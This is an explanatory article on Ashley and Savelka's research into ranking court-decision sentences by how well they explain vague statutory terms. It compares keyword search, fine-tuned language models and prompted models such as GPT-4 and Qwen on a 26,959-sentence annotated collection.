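# Kevin D. Ashley and Jaromir Savelka on statutory interpretation and large language models

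## Vague statutory terms and the collection of 26,959 labelled sentences

Kevin D. Ashley, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, builds computer models of legal reasoning and received Stanford's Codex Prize for computational law in 2022, according to the law school's profile *Kevin D. Ashley*. Jaromir Savelka is now a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the US National Institute of Justice's *Jaromir Savelka* (2019), he recounts doing his doctorate at Pittsburgh while working as a data scientist for a law firm, with two years of funding from the institute. Since at least 2016, the two have worked on whether a computer can help a lawyer find out what a vague term in a statute means.

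### Why lawyers search for sentences

Legislatures have to use general words because they write rules for situations they cannot foresee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such words "open-textured", meaning that they clearly apply to some things and doubtfully to others. His stock example is the rule "No vehicles in the park", which clearly bans a truck but may or may not ban a bicycle. Šavelka and Ashley (2016) used this rule in *Extracting Case Law Sentences for Argumentation about the Meaning of Statutory Terms* to show what kind of sentence a lawyer hopes to find. A sentence that classes a golf cart as a vehicle helps the lawyer argue about what the word covers, while one reporting that the park where no vehicles are allowed closed for a month is almost worthless, even though it contains the same word.

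Lawyers look to court decisions because a judge who applies a provision usually has to clarify its terms first. Past usage also carries authority, because the doctrine of precedent often requires courts to follow earlier rulings of courts at the same or a higher level (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*).

Much of this work uses the same example, taken from section 203 of title 29 of the US Code, the definitions section of the federal minimum-wage law. The section defines an "enterprise" as related activities that one or more persons perform, under unified operation or common control, for a "common business purpose". In *Discovering Explanatory Sentences in Legal Case Decisions Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Savelka and Ashley (2021) imagine one person who owns two restaurants in different parts of a city. The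 wording of the statute does not settle whether the restaurants are one enterprise.

A search of court decisions for the phrase finds some useful sentences. According to one, common ownership of two businesses is not enough to establish a common business purpose. According to another, courts have found a joint profit motive insufficient. Together, these rule out the two easiest arguments for treating the restaurants as one. The same search also returns "The third test is 'common business purpose,'" which does not help interpret the phrase. A more helpful sentence, in the Library Innovation Lab's plain-language account of the project, *Computational Support for Statutory Interpretation with Caselaw Access Project Data* (2019), lists signs of a common purpose, including unified operation and interdependency. The lawyer can then ask, for example, whether the restaurants share staff or suppliers.

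Useful sentences can contradict each other. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) includes a mock-up search screen with a sentence according to which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the profit motive as a common business purpose "if shared". This conflicts with the sentence on joint profit motive. A lawyer would want both, one to cite and one to answer. Ashley and Savelka set out to measure whether a sentence helps in an argument about meaning, not whether it states the law correctly.

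### The task and the collection

In his dissertation, *Discovering sentences for argumentation about the meaning of statutory terms* (2020), Savelka defined this piece of legal research as a task for a computer. He and Ashley also described the task in a journal article published online in 2021 and in print in 2022. The program receives a statutory term, its source provision (the section of the statute in which the term appears) and a list of sentences from court decisions that mention the term. It should rank the sentences by usefulness. Useful sentences include definitions and tests, restatements of what the term does or does not mean, examples and counterexamples, and passages that show how a court decides whether something is an example.

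Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* that ordinary search engines do this badly because they favour text that resembles the query. The closest match to a statutory provision is a court's quotation of it, which is no use to a lawyer who already has the statute open.

Testing programs on the task required a large number of sentences labelled by hand. The 2016 pilot covered three terms and 243 sentences, drawn from only the top 20 decisions for each term because labelling was expensive. By 2019 the collection had 4,635 sentences for the same three terms. The final version has 26,959 sentences for 42 terms from 20 areas of federal regulation, including "electronic signature", "switchblade knife" and "hazardous liquid".

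The sentences come from the Caselaw Access Project, a Harvard digitisation of the officially published decisions of US federal and state courts, with more than 6.7 million cases. Savelka and Ashley split the cases into about 0.8 billion sentences and extracted those that mention one of the 42 terms. Eleven law students first labelled each sentence for its explanatory value, meaning how much it helps to explain the term. Two annotators with law degrees then made a second pass, which produced the reference labels against which the later experiments score a model.

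### Four labels for explanatory value

Annotators choose a label by answering a series of questions in the guidelines. They ask whether the sentence gives any information beyond the source provision. If it does, they ask whether it explicitly elaborates on the meaning of the term and, if not, whether it at least gives useful context for working out that meaning. They must also check that the court is using the term in the statute's sense.

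| Label | Answers that lead to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High value | Adds information; elaborates explicitly on the meaning | "Screen output is considered an audiovisual work" (opening of a sentence about copyright) |
| Certain value | Adds information; no explicit elaboration, but useful context | A court's finding that duty titles "were not numbers, symbols, or other identifying particulars" |
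| Potential value | Adds information, perhaps very little; no useful context for the meaning | "Avionics are aircraft radios and navigation equipment." |
| No value | Adds nothing to the provision | "Derives independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" (opening of a longer quotation) |

The "certain value" example is from the 2016 pilot and the other three are from the final collection. The last one quotes a statutory definition of a trade secret that closely parallels the federal source provision, so it adds nothing new. The source provision for "navigation equipment" allows the government to require vessels to install such equipment. The avionics sentence is about aircraft radios, so it does little to explain that provision, even though it looks like a definition. Savelka and Ashley also give use of the term "in a completely different meaning" as a ground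 for "no value", so an annotator had to decide whether aircraft equipment is completely different from ship equipment or only somewhat different.

A sentence's label depends on both its content and the source provision. One sentence in the collection quotes a definition of "semiconductor chip product" and seems helpful, but it has no value because the definition is the source provision itself. A sentence that quotes the statutory definition of "aural transfer" has high value because the court supplies that definition from elsewhere in the law.

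Savelka and colleagues, in their paper on explaining legal concepts, count 1,853 sentences with high value, about 7% of the collection. These are unevenly spread across the terms. "Fermented liquor" has 402 of them, more than a fifth, while "leadership role in an organization" has none, so no program can rank a high-value sentence first for that term.

### How far the annotators agreed

Agreement between annotators is harder to measure than it looks, because people agree by luck. In the pilot, 131 of the 243 sentences ended up as "potential value". Two people who handed out the four labels blindly, in the proportions of the pilot's final labels, would still match on about 36% of sentences. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

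alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Savelka and Ashley report an alpha of 0.79 for the two annotators with law degrees, which means that they disagreed about a fifth as much as chance would predict. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) gives Krippendorff's rule of thumb that 0.80 counts as reliable and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions. It also cites a 2023 review of 29 publications on labelled legal data in which the average alpha was 0.677 and the highest 0.78, so 0.79 is good for this field. The two annotators were making a second pass, however, and if they could see the students' labels while they worked, that common starting point would have raised their agreement.

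The students did much worse. In the paper on textual analysis with GPT-4, Savelka and colleagues report that the students' alphas against the reference labels ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, with one group above 0.5 and the other below 0.4. They conclude that the task is very demanding and needs specialised legal expertise. Fatigue may also have played a part, since Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues mention it as a general hazard of this kind of work. They report that two students labelled each sentence, or nearly 5,000 judgments per student if the work was evenly divided.

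Experts disagree too, and the 2016 pilot has the most detailed record of how. Its two annotators, both with law degrees, chose the same label for 172 of the 243 sentences. Of the 71 disagreements, 67 were between neighbouring labels, and neither annotator saw high value in a sentence where the other saw none. Just over half of the disagreements were between "certain" and "potential". One annotator chose the higher label in 48 of the 71 cases. The two largely agreed on which sentences were better but differed over where one label ended and the next began.

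The annotators disagreed about the sentence on duty titles in the table. The statutory term "identifying particular" comes from the Privacy Act, and the issue was whether a job title can identify a person. One annotator chose "high value" and the other "certain value". After discussion they settled on "certain value", reasoning that the court was not trying to elaborate on the term but that a reader could still conclude that duty titles fall outside it. The final collection contains a very similar sentence labelled "high value", in which a court states that the duty titles in the case "do not qualify as identifying particulars". The two labels come from rounds of annotation years apart, and the wording differs slightly, but a lawyer would probably learn the same thing from either sentence.

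The task has nearly right answers at the two ends of the scale, since few lawyers would dispute that a bare quotation of the statute is useless or that an explicit test for the term is valuable. In the middle, the reference label is better understood as the careful judgment of two people. The definitions leave room for disagreement, since "certain value" covers sentences that support even "modest or quite vague" conclusions and "potential value" covers information that is "even quite marginal". A model that confuses those two labels may be making the kind of judgment on which trained lawyers disagree. It makes a much clearer error if it mistakes a quotation of the statute for an explanation.

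### Language models, fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting

The experiments on this collection mostly use language models, which are programs that have learned to predict words from a very large body of text. RoBERTa, the model in the 2021 paper, learned by filling in hidden words, while GPT models learn to predict the next word. Although neither task is about statutory interpretation, a model must learn a great deal about grammar, meaning and what different kinds of document look like to do either well. What it learns is stored in adjustable numbers called parameters. Savelka and Ashley chose the small version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters.

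Two common ways to apply a language model to a new task are fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples. The model predicts labels for thousands of court sentences, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error between the predictions and the reference labels. Savelka and Ashley used this method in 2021 to build models that rank the sentences. Zero-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes instructions in ordinary language, adds the term, the provision and the sentence, and asks for a label, with zero labelled examples in the prompt. In 2023 Savelka, Ashley and their colleagues tried this with GPT-4, using nearly the same guidelines that the students had followed.

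Fine-tuning needs many labels before the model is useful, whereas zero-shot prompting needs them only to check the results, which is an advantage when each label takes a trained reader's time. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* (Wang and Savelka, 2026) compares both approaches on the same 26,959 sentences, five years after their release. The labels have been on the public web since 2021, so the training data of newer models may include them, which could make tests of those models unreliable.

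## Ranking court sentences by how well they explain a term

### Why keyword search falls short

Finding the sentences that contain "common business purpose" is easy. Putting them in a useful order is harder, and many legal search systems do it with something close to BM25, a standard formula for matching a query to a text. For each word in the query, BM25 multiplies a weight for the word's rarity by a factor that grows with the number of times the word occurs. Leaving aside the length of the text, that factor is

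f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k)

where f is the number of occurrences and k is a constant, often set at about 1.2. One occurrence gives 1, two give 1.38 and three give 1.57. The full formula can also mark down long texts, but Savelka and Ashley tuned it so that it did not.

Every sentence in their collection already contains the term, so BM25 ranks sentences mainly by how often they repeat it. The sentences it favours are often very long. A passage that a court has copied from a statute can easily fit this pattern, and the formula does not distinguish it from a judge's explanation.

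One remedy is to consider the surrounding text. Savelka and Ashley's stronger BM25 baseline adds a second score for the match between the whole provision and the whole decision, because a decision that uses a term repeatedly is more likely to discuss its meaning. According to the Library Innovation Lab's account of the earlier study of three terms, matching the query directly to sentences gave "mediocre results" and adding context was the crucial improvement. But context mostly helps to find the right decision or paragraph, and the program must still identify which sentence there explains the term.

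### Scoring a ranked list

To compare rankings, these studies use normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each sentence has a gain that depends on its reference label: 3 for high value, 2 for certain, 1 for potential and 0 for none. The formula divides each gain by a number that grows with the sentence's position, adds up the first k results and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

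DCG@k = sum, for positions i = 1 to k, of gain(i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the ideal order

Suppose a program ranks three sentences, worth 3, 2 and 0, in the order 0, 3, 2. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the total is 0 + 1.89 + 1 = 2.89. The ideal order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26. The score is 2.89 ÷ 4.26, or about 0.68.

Savelka and Ashley used that version in 2021. In 2026, Wang and Savelka replaced the plain gain with 2 to the power of the label's value, minus 1, so a high-value sentence counts 7, a certain-value one 3 and a potential-value one 1. The same ranking then scores 5.92 ÷ 8.89, or about 0.67, which is close to its score with the plain gain. The two versions can differ more, however. If the program had only swapped the top two sentences, giving the order 2, 3, 0, the plain gain would yield 0.91 and the exponential gain 0.83.

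Most of the studies report NDCG@10 and NDCG@100. A hundred results would be far too many for an ordinary web search, but Savelka and Ashley reason that a lawyer who sees good results near the top may keep reading.

Even random rankings score well above 0. In the 2021 experiment they averaged 0.43 at 10 and 0.63 at 100, which gives a baseline for the other scores. The second figure is high partly because many terms have short lists, where the first hundred sentences include a large share of the useful ones. NDCG also has no penalty for repetition, so ten near-copies of one good sentence can get a perfect score. Savelka and Ashley list diversity among the top results as future work.

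### Three fine-tuned models in 2021

Savelka and Ashley fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa that differed only in their input. The sentence model received the court sentence alone, the term model received the statutory term and the sentence, and the provision model received the whole source provision and the sentence.

Each model gives a probability for each of the four labels. Savelka and Ashley turned the probabilities into a single score by taking the expected value:

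score = 0 × P(no value) + 1 × P(potential) + 2 × P(certain) + 3 × P(high)

Suppose a model gives each of two sentences a 60% chance of "certain value". It gives the first a 40% chance of "high value" and the second a 40% chance of "potential value". Both sentences would get the same label, but the first ranks higher because its score is 2.4 and the second's is 1.6.

Savelka and Ashley used six-fold cross-validation. They split the 42 terms into six groups of seven, trained on four groups, used the fifth to choose the best saved version of the model, and tested on the sixth. They rotated the groups until every term had been in the test group. In each test, the model therefore ranked sentences for terms that were not in its fine-tuning data, as it would have to for a lawyer with a new question.

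They also classed a term as "large" if it has more than 550 sentences, and as "dense" if a fairly high share of its sentences are valuable. The table gives NDCG@10 and NDCG@100 for all 42 terms and for the two groups of large terms, which have six terms each.

| Method (2021) | All terms | Large sparse terms | Large dense terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
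| BM25 with context | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| Random forest on hand-made features | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
| Sentence model | 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.77 |
| Term model | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.77 |
| Provision model | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.80 |

The provision model's lead over the simple baselines is well supported (p = 0.0002). Its lead over the random forest, an earlier model that combines many decision trees and uses 161 hand-designed features, is much less certain. Savelka and Ashley say only that their new models "appear to improve" on earlier work, and the provision model's NDCG@10 varies considerably from term to term (standard deviation 0.19). The improvement also comes from the dense terms. On large sparse terms, where a lawyer has the most useless sentences to read through, the random forest was clearly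 better over the first hundred results.

The sentence model beat BM25 even though its input didn't specify which term to explain. It ranked headings and other fragments at the bottom. It also ranked sentences lower if they had section numbers, tangled structure or abrupt beginnings, which are typical of quoted statutes, and ranked sentences of the form "X is Y" higher. These are good rules of thumb, but they sometimes fail. For "aural transfer", where the lawyer needs a quoted definition, the model's NDCG@100 was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for a random order. The model could also rank the avionics sentence too high, because it looks like a definition but isn't one.

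The second model's input included the term, so it could use the way a sentence treats the term. It gave high ranks to sentences that put the term in quotation marks and to sentences about whether something has, or qualifies as, what the term describes. One sentence that it ranked highly and the sentence model missed contains the remark "that does not mean that all wing designs have independent economic value". But its input did not include the statute, so it could not detect when a court was only repeating the statute. For example, it ranked the quoted definition of "semiconductor chip product" near the top.

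The provision model largely fixed this problem. It was good at identifying sentences that merely repeat the source provision, and Savelka and Ashley think that keeping these out of the top positions greatly improves NDCG. That would explain why the model came first even though its input didn't specify which term in the provision was at issue.

For three large sparse terms, many sentences use the term in a different sense, and the model "completely failed to learn" to rank those sentences lower. The "no value" label may be part of the difficulty, since it applies both to quotations, which are too close to the provision, and to sentences that use the term in another sense, which are unrelated to it. Learning to rank sentences lower when they resemble the provision would not help the model rank the unrelated ones lower. Savelka and Ashley suggest that the collection may be too small for the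 model to learn the distinction.

### How many labels a model needs

All three models depended on thousands of expensive labels. In 2025, Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues tested how many of those labels were necessary. They fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa, a newer model of the same general type, with 184 million and 435 million parameters. Their models read the term, the sentence and the provision together, a combination that Savelka and Ashley had proposed as a next step. The team used two of the six groups of terms, with more than 11,000 sentences, as a fixed test set. For the other terms, they varied the number of randomly chosen training sentences from 100 to 1,000 per term.

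The larger model needed surprisingly few labeled sentences. Its NDCG@10 was 0.733 with up to 100 sentences per term, 0.773 with 500 and 0.790 with all of them. The smaller model went from 0.422 to 0.496 to 0.681 and was still improving at the end. The larger model's exact figures should be read with some caution, because its score dropped to 0.744 with 600 sentences and some settings varied widely between runs. Still, it seems to learn most of what it can from this collection with a few hundred labels per term. Labeling that many takes some work, since even 100 sentences for each of the 28 terms outside the test set could mean 2,800 labels.

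The smaller model improved when an already trained model picked the 1,000 most promising sentences per term, reaching 0.679, almost its score with the full data. The larger model gained little. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues treat this selection method as a best case, because a team starting from nothing would have no trained model to pick the sentences.

They then tried using almost no training labels. They gave Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, the annotation guidelines and asked it to label every sentence in the test set. The prompt included four labelled examples, one for each label, but they did not fine-tune the model. To rank the sentences, they took the probabilities that Qwen assigned to the four possible answers and calculated the expected value, as Savelka and Ashley had done.

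Qwen chose the right label only 51% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 had on a small sample in 2023, but its ranking scored 0.777 on NDCG@10 and 0.853 on NDCG@100. A ranking only requires better sentences to get higher scores, so a model that consistently rates sentences too high or too low can mislabel many of them and still order them well. A revised prompt with a clearer definition of "certain value" raised accuracy to 54% but lowered NDCG@10 to 0.766. Anyone choosing a model for legal search by its labelling accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one.

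The whole run took less than 18 minutes on four high-end chips, which comes to about $4 at the team's quoted rental price of $3.32 per chip per hour.

Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues conclude that a model like Qwen is sufficient for the task and that training on human labels will rarely do better, but their own figures only partly support this. In earlier work, two of them averaged the scores of four fine-tuned DeBERTa-large models, a method they call voting. This scored 0.817 on the first ten results, better than Qwen, and 0.801 on the first hundred, worse than Qwen. The fine-tuned models would therefore be better for a lawyer who reads one screen of results, and Qwen for one who reads several pages.

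### Ranking with stated probabilities in 2026

Wang and Savelka tested seven prompted models on all 42 terms. Each prompt contained a shortened version of the annotation guidelines, the term, the source provision and a batch of 25 sentences. For each sentence, the model wrote out a probability for each of the four labels, and Wang and Savelka then ranked the sentences by expected value. In the Qwen experiment, the probabilities came from inside the model instead. Because the probabilities were now written text, the program sometimes had to repair errors such as "0. nine". In earlier tests, this prompt had worked better than asking for a label directly, with or without examples.

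For comparison, Wang and Savelka fine-tuned six versions of ModernBERT, a recent successor to the 2021 models. The best version again took the provision and the sentence as input. The table shows the main results alongside those from 2025.

| Model | Approach | NDCG@10 / @100 | Gain and test terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, single model | Fine-tuned | 0.790 / 0.786 | Plain, 14 terms |
| DeBERTa-large with voting | Fine-tuned | 0.817 / 0.801 | Plain, 14 terms |
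| Qwen 2.5 72B | Prompted, four examples | 0.777 / 0.853 | Plain, 14 terms |
| ModernBERT, provision and sentence | Fine-tuned | 0.66 / 0.77 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.51 / 0.69 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 0.58 / 0.75 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| Llama 4 Scout | Prompted | 0.59 / 0.75 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| Qwen 3 32B | Prompted | 0.65 / 0.80 | Exponential, 42 terms |
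| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted | 0.70 / 0.81 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 0.77 / 0.85 | Exponential, 42 terms |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted | 0.82 / 0.87 | Exponential, 42 terms |

GPT-5.4 did best on large sparse terms, where the fine-tuned models had done poorly. It scored 0.81 at 10 and 0.79 at 100, against 0.53 and 0.51 for the ModernBERT version that did best overall. This group includes the terms that many of the sentences use in the wrong sense, so GPT-5.4 may be better at detecting when a court means something else. Wang and Savelka credit the larger models with a better grasp of meaning, but they do not test whether detecting wrong senses explains the difference.

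More context made the fine-tuned models worse. ModernBERT's overall score fell from 0.66 / 0.77 to 0.59 / 0.74 when the input was the sentence inside its surrounding paragraph, and to 0.56 / 0.70 when the input included the sentence both alone and in its paragraph. Wang and Savelka think that the extra text obscures the few words that matter. Context helped in the 2019 study because a keyword formula cannot assess a sentence's meaning, so it benefits from information about whether the decision as a whole is relevant. ModernBERT can already assess the sentence to some extent, and the paragraph adds text that can interfere with that assessment.

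Marking the term inside the provision also lowered the score, to 0.51 / 0.67. Wang and Savelka attribute this to the special markers, which were new to the model when fine-tuning began. DeBERTa had received the term as ordinary text, which may be safer.

### Does prompting beat fine-tuning?

The title of Wang and Savelka's paper is true of their best models, but the choice of model mattered more than the use of prompting. Only three of the seven prompted models beat the best ModernBERT version at both cut-offs. Qwen 3 was slightly behind it at 10 and ahead at 100, while GPT-4o and the two Llama models did worse at both.

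The comparison with DeBERTa is closer than Wang and Savelka suggest. They cite the single model's 0.79 / 0.79 and leave out the result with voting. At 10, GPT-5.4's 0.82 about equals the voting system's 0.817. The studies also used different gain formulas and different test terms, and the worked example above shows that the formula alone can change a score by 0.08. GPT-5.4's lead at 100, 0.87 against 0.801, is more persuasive, but it is subject to the same differences in formula and terms.

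Savelka and Ashley originally reported 0.71 / 0.80 for the 2021 provision model, but Wang and Savelka list it at 0.68 / 0.77. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the new gain formula. In the same table, the model still beats GPT-5.4 on the first ten results for large dense terms, by 0.95 to 0.80. That group has only six terms, so this is only weak evidence that fine-tuning works well where good examples are plentiful.

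The fine-tuned DeBERTa models are also much smaller, with at most 435 million parameters compared with 72 billion for Qwen 2.5. Neither study fine-tuned a large model, as Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. The experiments show that a very good large model given instructions can beat a small model trained on thousands of labels, but not whether training on those labels would improve the large model too.

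Results on other tasks often favour fine-tuning. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, sorted sentences from US Supreme Court and Texas criminal decisions into six roles, such as fact, issue and conclusion, and found that fine-tuning substantially outperformed prompting alone. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one at judging sentiment, but most did worse at identifying genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Explanatory value is also a label defined by guidelines, so GPT-5.4's success here goes against that pattern. The age of the models may matter too. According to *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), Chalkidis found in 2023 that GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, did worse than a fine-tuned legal model on every task in a standard legal benchmark.

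A law firm or court may still choose between the models based on setup time. GPT-5.4 ranked the full collection in about five minutes. ModernBERT could score it in two or three minutes, but only after someone had labeled the training sentences and the model had trained for roughly three hours on three powerful graphics processors.

It remains unclear whether GPT-5.4 had already seen the labels. Wang and Savelka report no test for this, and the only reason to suspect it is that the labels have been public since 2021. GPT-4o is also newer than the labels and still did badly, so exposure alone would not guarantee a high score. The simplest check would be to label sentences for a few terms outside the 42. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues estimate that a few dozen sentences per term would probably be enough to test a model. A trained annotator could label that many in an afternoon.

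## GPT models as annotators of legal text

Scholars who study courts often need labelled text, for example to count how often judges mention certain facts when they uphold a police search. Labelling text by its meaning or function is called semantic annotation, and research teams usually pay law students to do it. In 2023, Ashley, Savelka and their colleagues ran several tests of whether GPT models could take over some of this work.

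### GPT-4 and the students' guidelines

In June 2023, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 the law students' guidelines for labelling explanatory value, with only small changes. They cut the remarks about the students' spreadsheets, replaced "students" with "system", turned a flowchart into a list of questions and left out several examples to save space. The prompt was still several pages long. GPT-4 then labelled 256 sentences, one at a time, for five terms, including "digital musical recording" and "semiconductor chip product". This cost more than $20. The team kept the sample small because labelling the full collection at that rate would have cost over $2,000.

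Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's labels of one kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases of that kind that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Averaged over the four labels, GPT-4's precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.46, which gives an F1 of 0.53. Because the average weights each label by its frequency, recall equals accuracy, so GPT-4 chose the reference label for 46% of the sentences. Its Krippendorff's alpha against the reference labels was 0.51, within the range of the better group of students. Savelka and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs on par with well-trained law students.

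GPT-4 could have an alpha of 0.51 while mislabelling 54% of sentences only if the alpha counts confusion between neighbouring labels as less serious than confusion between distant ones, and if most of GPT-4's errors were between neighbouring labels. With four labels, chance alone produces disagreement at most about 75% of the time, so if every disagreement counted equally, GPT-4's alpha would be no more than 1 − 0.54 ÷ 0.75 = 0.28. This explanation fits the errors the team describes, since GPT-4 often moved "potential value" sentences one step down to "no value" or one step up to "certain value".

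The paper doesn't compare GPT-4 with a program that labels every sentence "potential value". Such a program would be right 62.5% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4, because 160 of the 256 sentences have that reference label. Its F1 would be 0.48, not far behind GPT-4's. But its alpha would be about −0.07 if the labels are treated as evenly spaced steps, and −0.14 if all disagreements count equally. Unlike a constant answer, GPT-4's labels contain some information about which sentences are better.

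"On par with law students" therefore means that GPT-4's labels were about as close to the reference labels as a good student's first pass, which still needed correcting. It does not mean that most of GPT-4's labels were right. The comparison is rough, because the students' scores appear to come from the whole original collection, while GPT-4 labelled sentences for only five of the collection's 42 terms.

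Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues say Qwen 2.5's later accuracy of 51% matches GPT-4's, but the 0.51 they give for GPT-4 seems to be its alpha rather than its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was about five percentage points higher than GPT-4's, with the help of labelled examples in its prompt.

### Batches, explanations and a narrower definition

Savelka and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same sentences one at a time and in batches of several dozen, in each case with and without an explanation before each label. They then repeated all four combinations with a narrower definition of "certain value". The table gives F1, accuracy and alpha.

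| What GPT-4 had to do | Original guidelines | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, label only | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Batch, labels only | 0.52 / 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.42 |
| One sentence, explanation first | 0.51 / 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.48 |
| Batch, explanations first | 0.37 / 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.27 |

Labelling sentences in batches is much cheaper because the long guidelines go into the prompt once for many sentences. Under the original guidelines, batching hardly changed F1 but lowered alpha from 0.51 to 0.42. GPT-4 got better at "potential value" and worse at the other three labels. Because "potential value" makes up most of the sample, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in F1, but alpha, which gives less weight to correct answers on the most common label, fell.

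Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing a label made the results worse, although this kind of prompting often improves a model's answers. The drop was larger when sentences were processed in batches, where the explanations were chains of yes-or-no answers to the questions in the guidelines. The labels were generally consistent with these answers, but GPT-4 answered yes far too often when the question was whether a sentence gives useful context. For example, it counted a sentence as useful for understanding "cybercrime" because the sentence mentioned a convention on the subject. In other cases the explanation was better than the label. One explanation noted that a sentence described what would not qualify as a digital musical recording, which is a good reason to choose "high value", but GPT-4 chose "certain value".

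Savelka and colleagues therefore replaced the loose definition of "certain value" with one that requires the sentence to elaborate on the meaning implicitly. F1 rose to 0.57, but alpha hardly changed and GPT-4 now used the label too rarely. The team wrote the new definition after studying errors on these same 256 sentences, so some improvement on them was to be expected. The same change helped Qwen on its much larger test set, so the gain is probably not only due to the sample. Still, none of the eight versions reached the 62.5% that giving every sentence the same label would have scored.

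The team also compared GPT-4's sets of labels with each other. The alphas between the four sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.78 under the original guidelines and from 0.27 to 0.83 under the revised ones. In eleven of the twelve pairs, the alpha was below the 0.79 between the two annotators with law degrees. Savelka and colleagues had set the model to minimise randomness, so they attribute the differences to the prompts and call the model "quite brittle".

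They describe the changes as small and related to formatting, which makes the finding sound a little stronger than it is. A batch places each sentence among others, and a written explanation can influence the label that follows it. But the rules for choosing a label were identical, and a researcher who switches to batches to save money would not expect substantially different data.

### One-sentence definitions

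In May, Savelka (2023) had already tried GPT-3.5 on three tasks that looked easier, giving the model only a one-sentence definition of each label (*Unlocking Practical Applications in Legal Domain*). In November, Savelka and Ashley (2023) added GPT-4 and a cheaper version of GPT-3.5 (*The unreasonable effectiveness of large language models in zero-shot semantic annotation*).

The first task uses 5,650 sentences from 50 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals on claims for post-traumatic stress disorder. The model labels each sentence as a finding, reasoning, evidence, a legal rule or a citation. In the second task, it sorts 3,783 clauses from commercial contracts into twelve types, such as insurance and governing law. In the third, it sorts 1,972 provisions of public health emergency law by whether they concern preparedness, response or recovery.

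Savelka and Ashley compared the GPT models with a random forest and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, both trained on most of the labelled data for each task. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model (2023) | Veterans' appeals | Contract clauses | Emergency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5, older version | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
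| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, very large batches | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 roughly matched the random forest on the first two tasks without any labelled examples, but RoBERTa scored higher on every task. In Savelka's May paper, RoBERTa needed between 100 and 250 labelled examples to overtake the older GPT-3.5 on veterans' appeals and emergency law, and between 250 and 500 on contracts. To overtake GPT-4's later scores, it would need about 250 examples on veterans' appeals and between 500 and 1,000 on contracts.

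In the veterans' decisions, GPT-4 did worst on the reasoning label, with an F1 of 0.52. Its precision was 0.44, so more than half of the sentences it labelled as reasoning were something else. The definitions separate reasoning from evidence by whose thinking a sentence reports. A doctor's assessment of a veteran's symptoms is evidence, while the Board's assessment of the doctor's report is reasoning. Savelka and Ashley suspect that a one-sentence definition cannot convey such a fine distinction and that fine-tuning may be the only solution. RoBERTa also scored lowest on this label, but its F1 was 0.72.

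They also write that GPT-4 mistook 654 evidence sentences for reasoning. That number cannot be right, because GPT-4 found 84% of the 2,416 evidence sentences and so missed fewer than 400. Savelka's May paper gives the same number for GPT-3.5, and it was probably carried over by mistake.

On emergency law, GPT-4 was no better than the older GPT-3.5. It was right about 53% of the time, whereas always answering "response" would have been right 62.4% of the time. GPT-4 labelled many response provisions as preparedness. Savelka and Ashley point out that the codebook often gave only the names of the categories, so the people who labelled the provisions probably relied on unwritten expertise. The definition of preparedness, an effort to plan for an emergency before it occurs, may also have contributed to these errors. Legislatures usually write emergency statutes before the emergency, so almost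 any provision on who should respond could be read as a plan.

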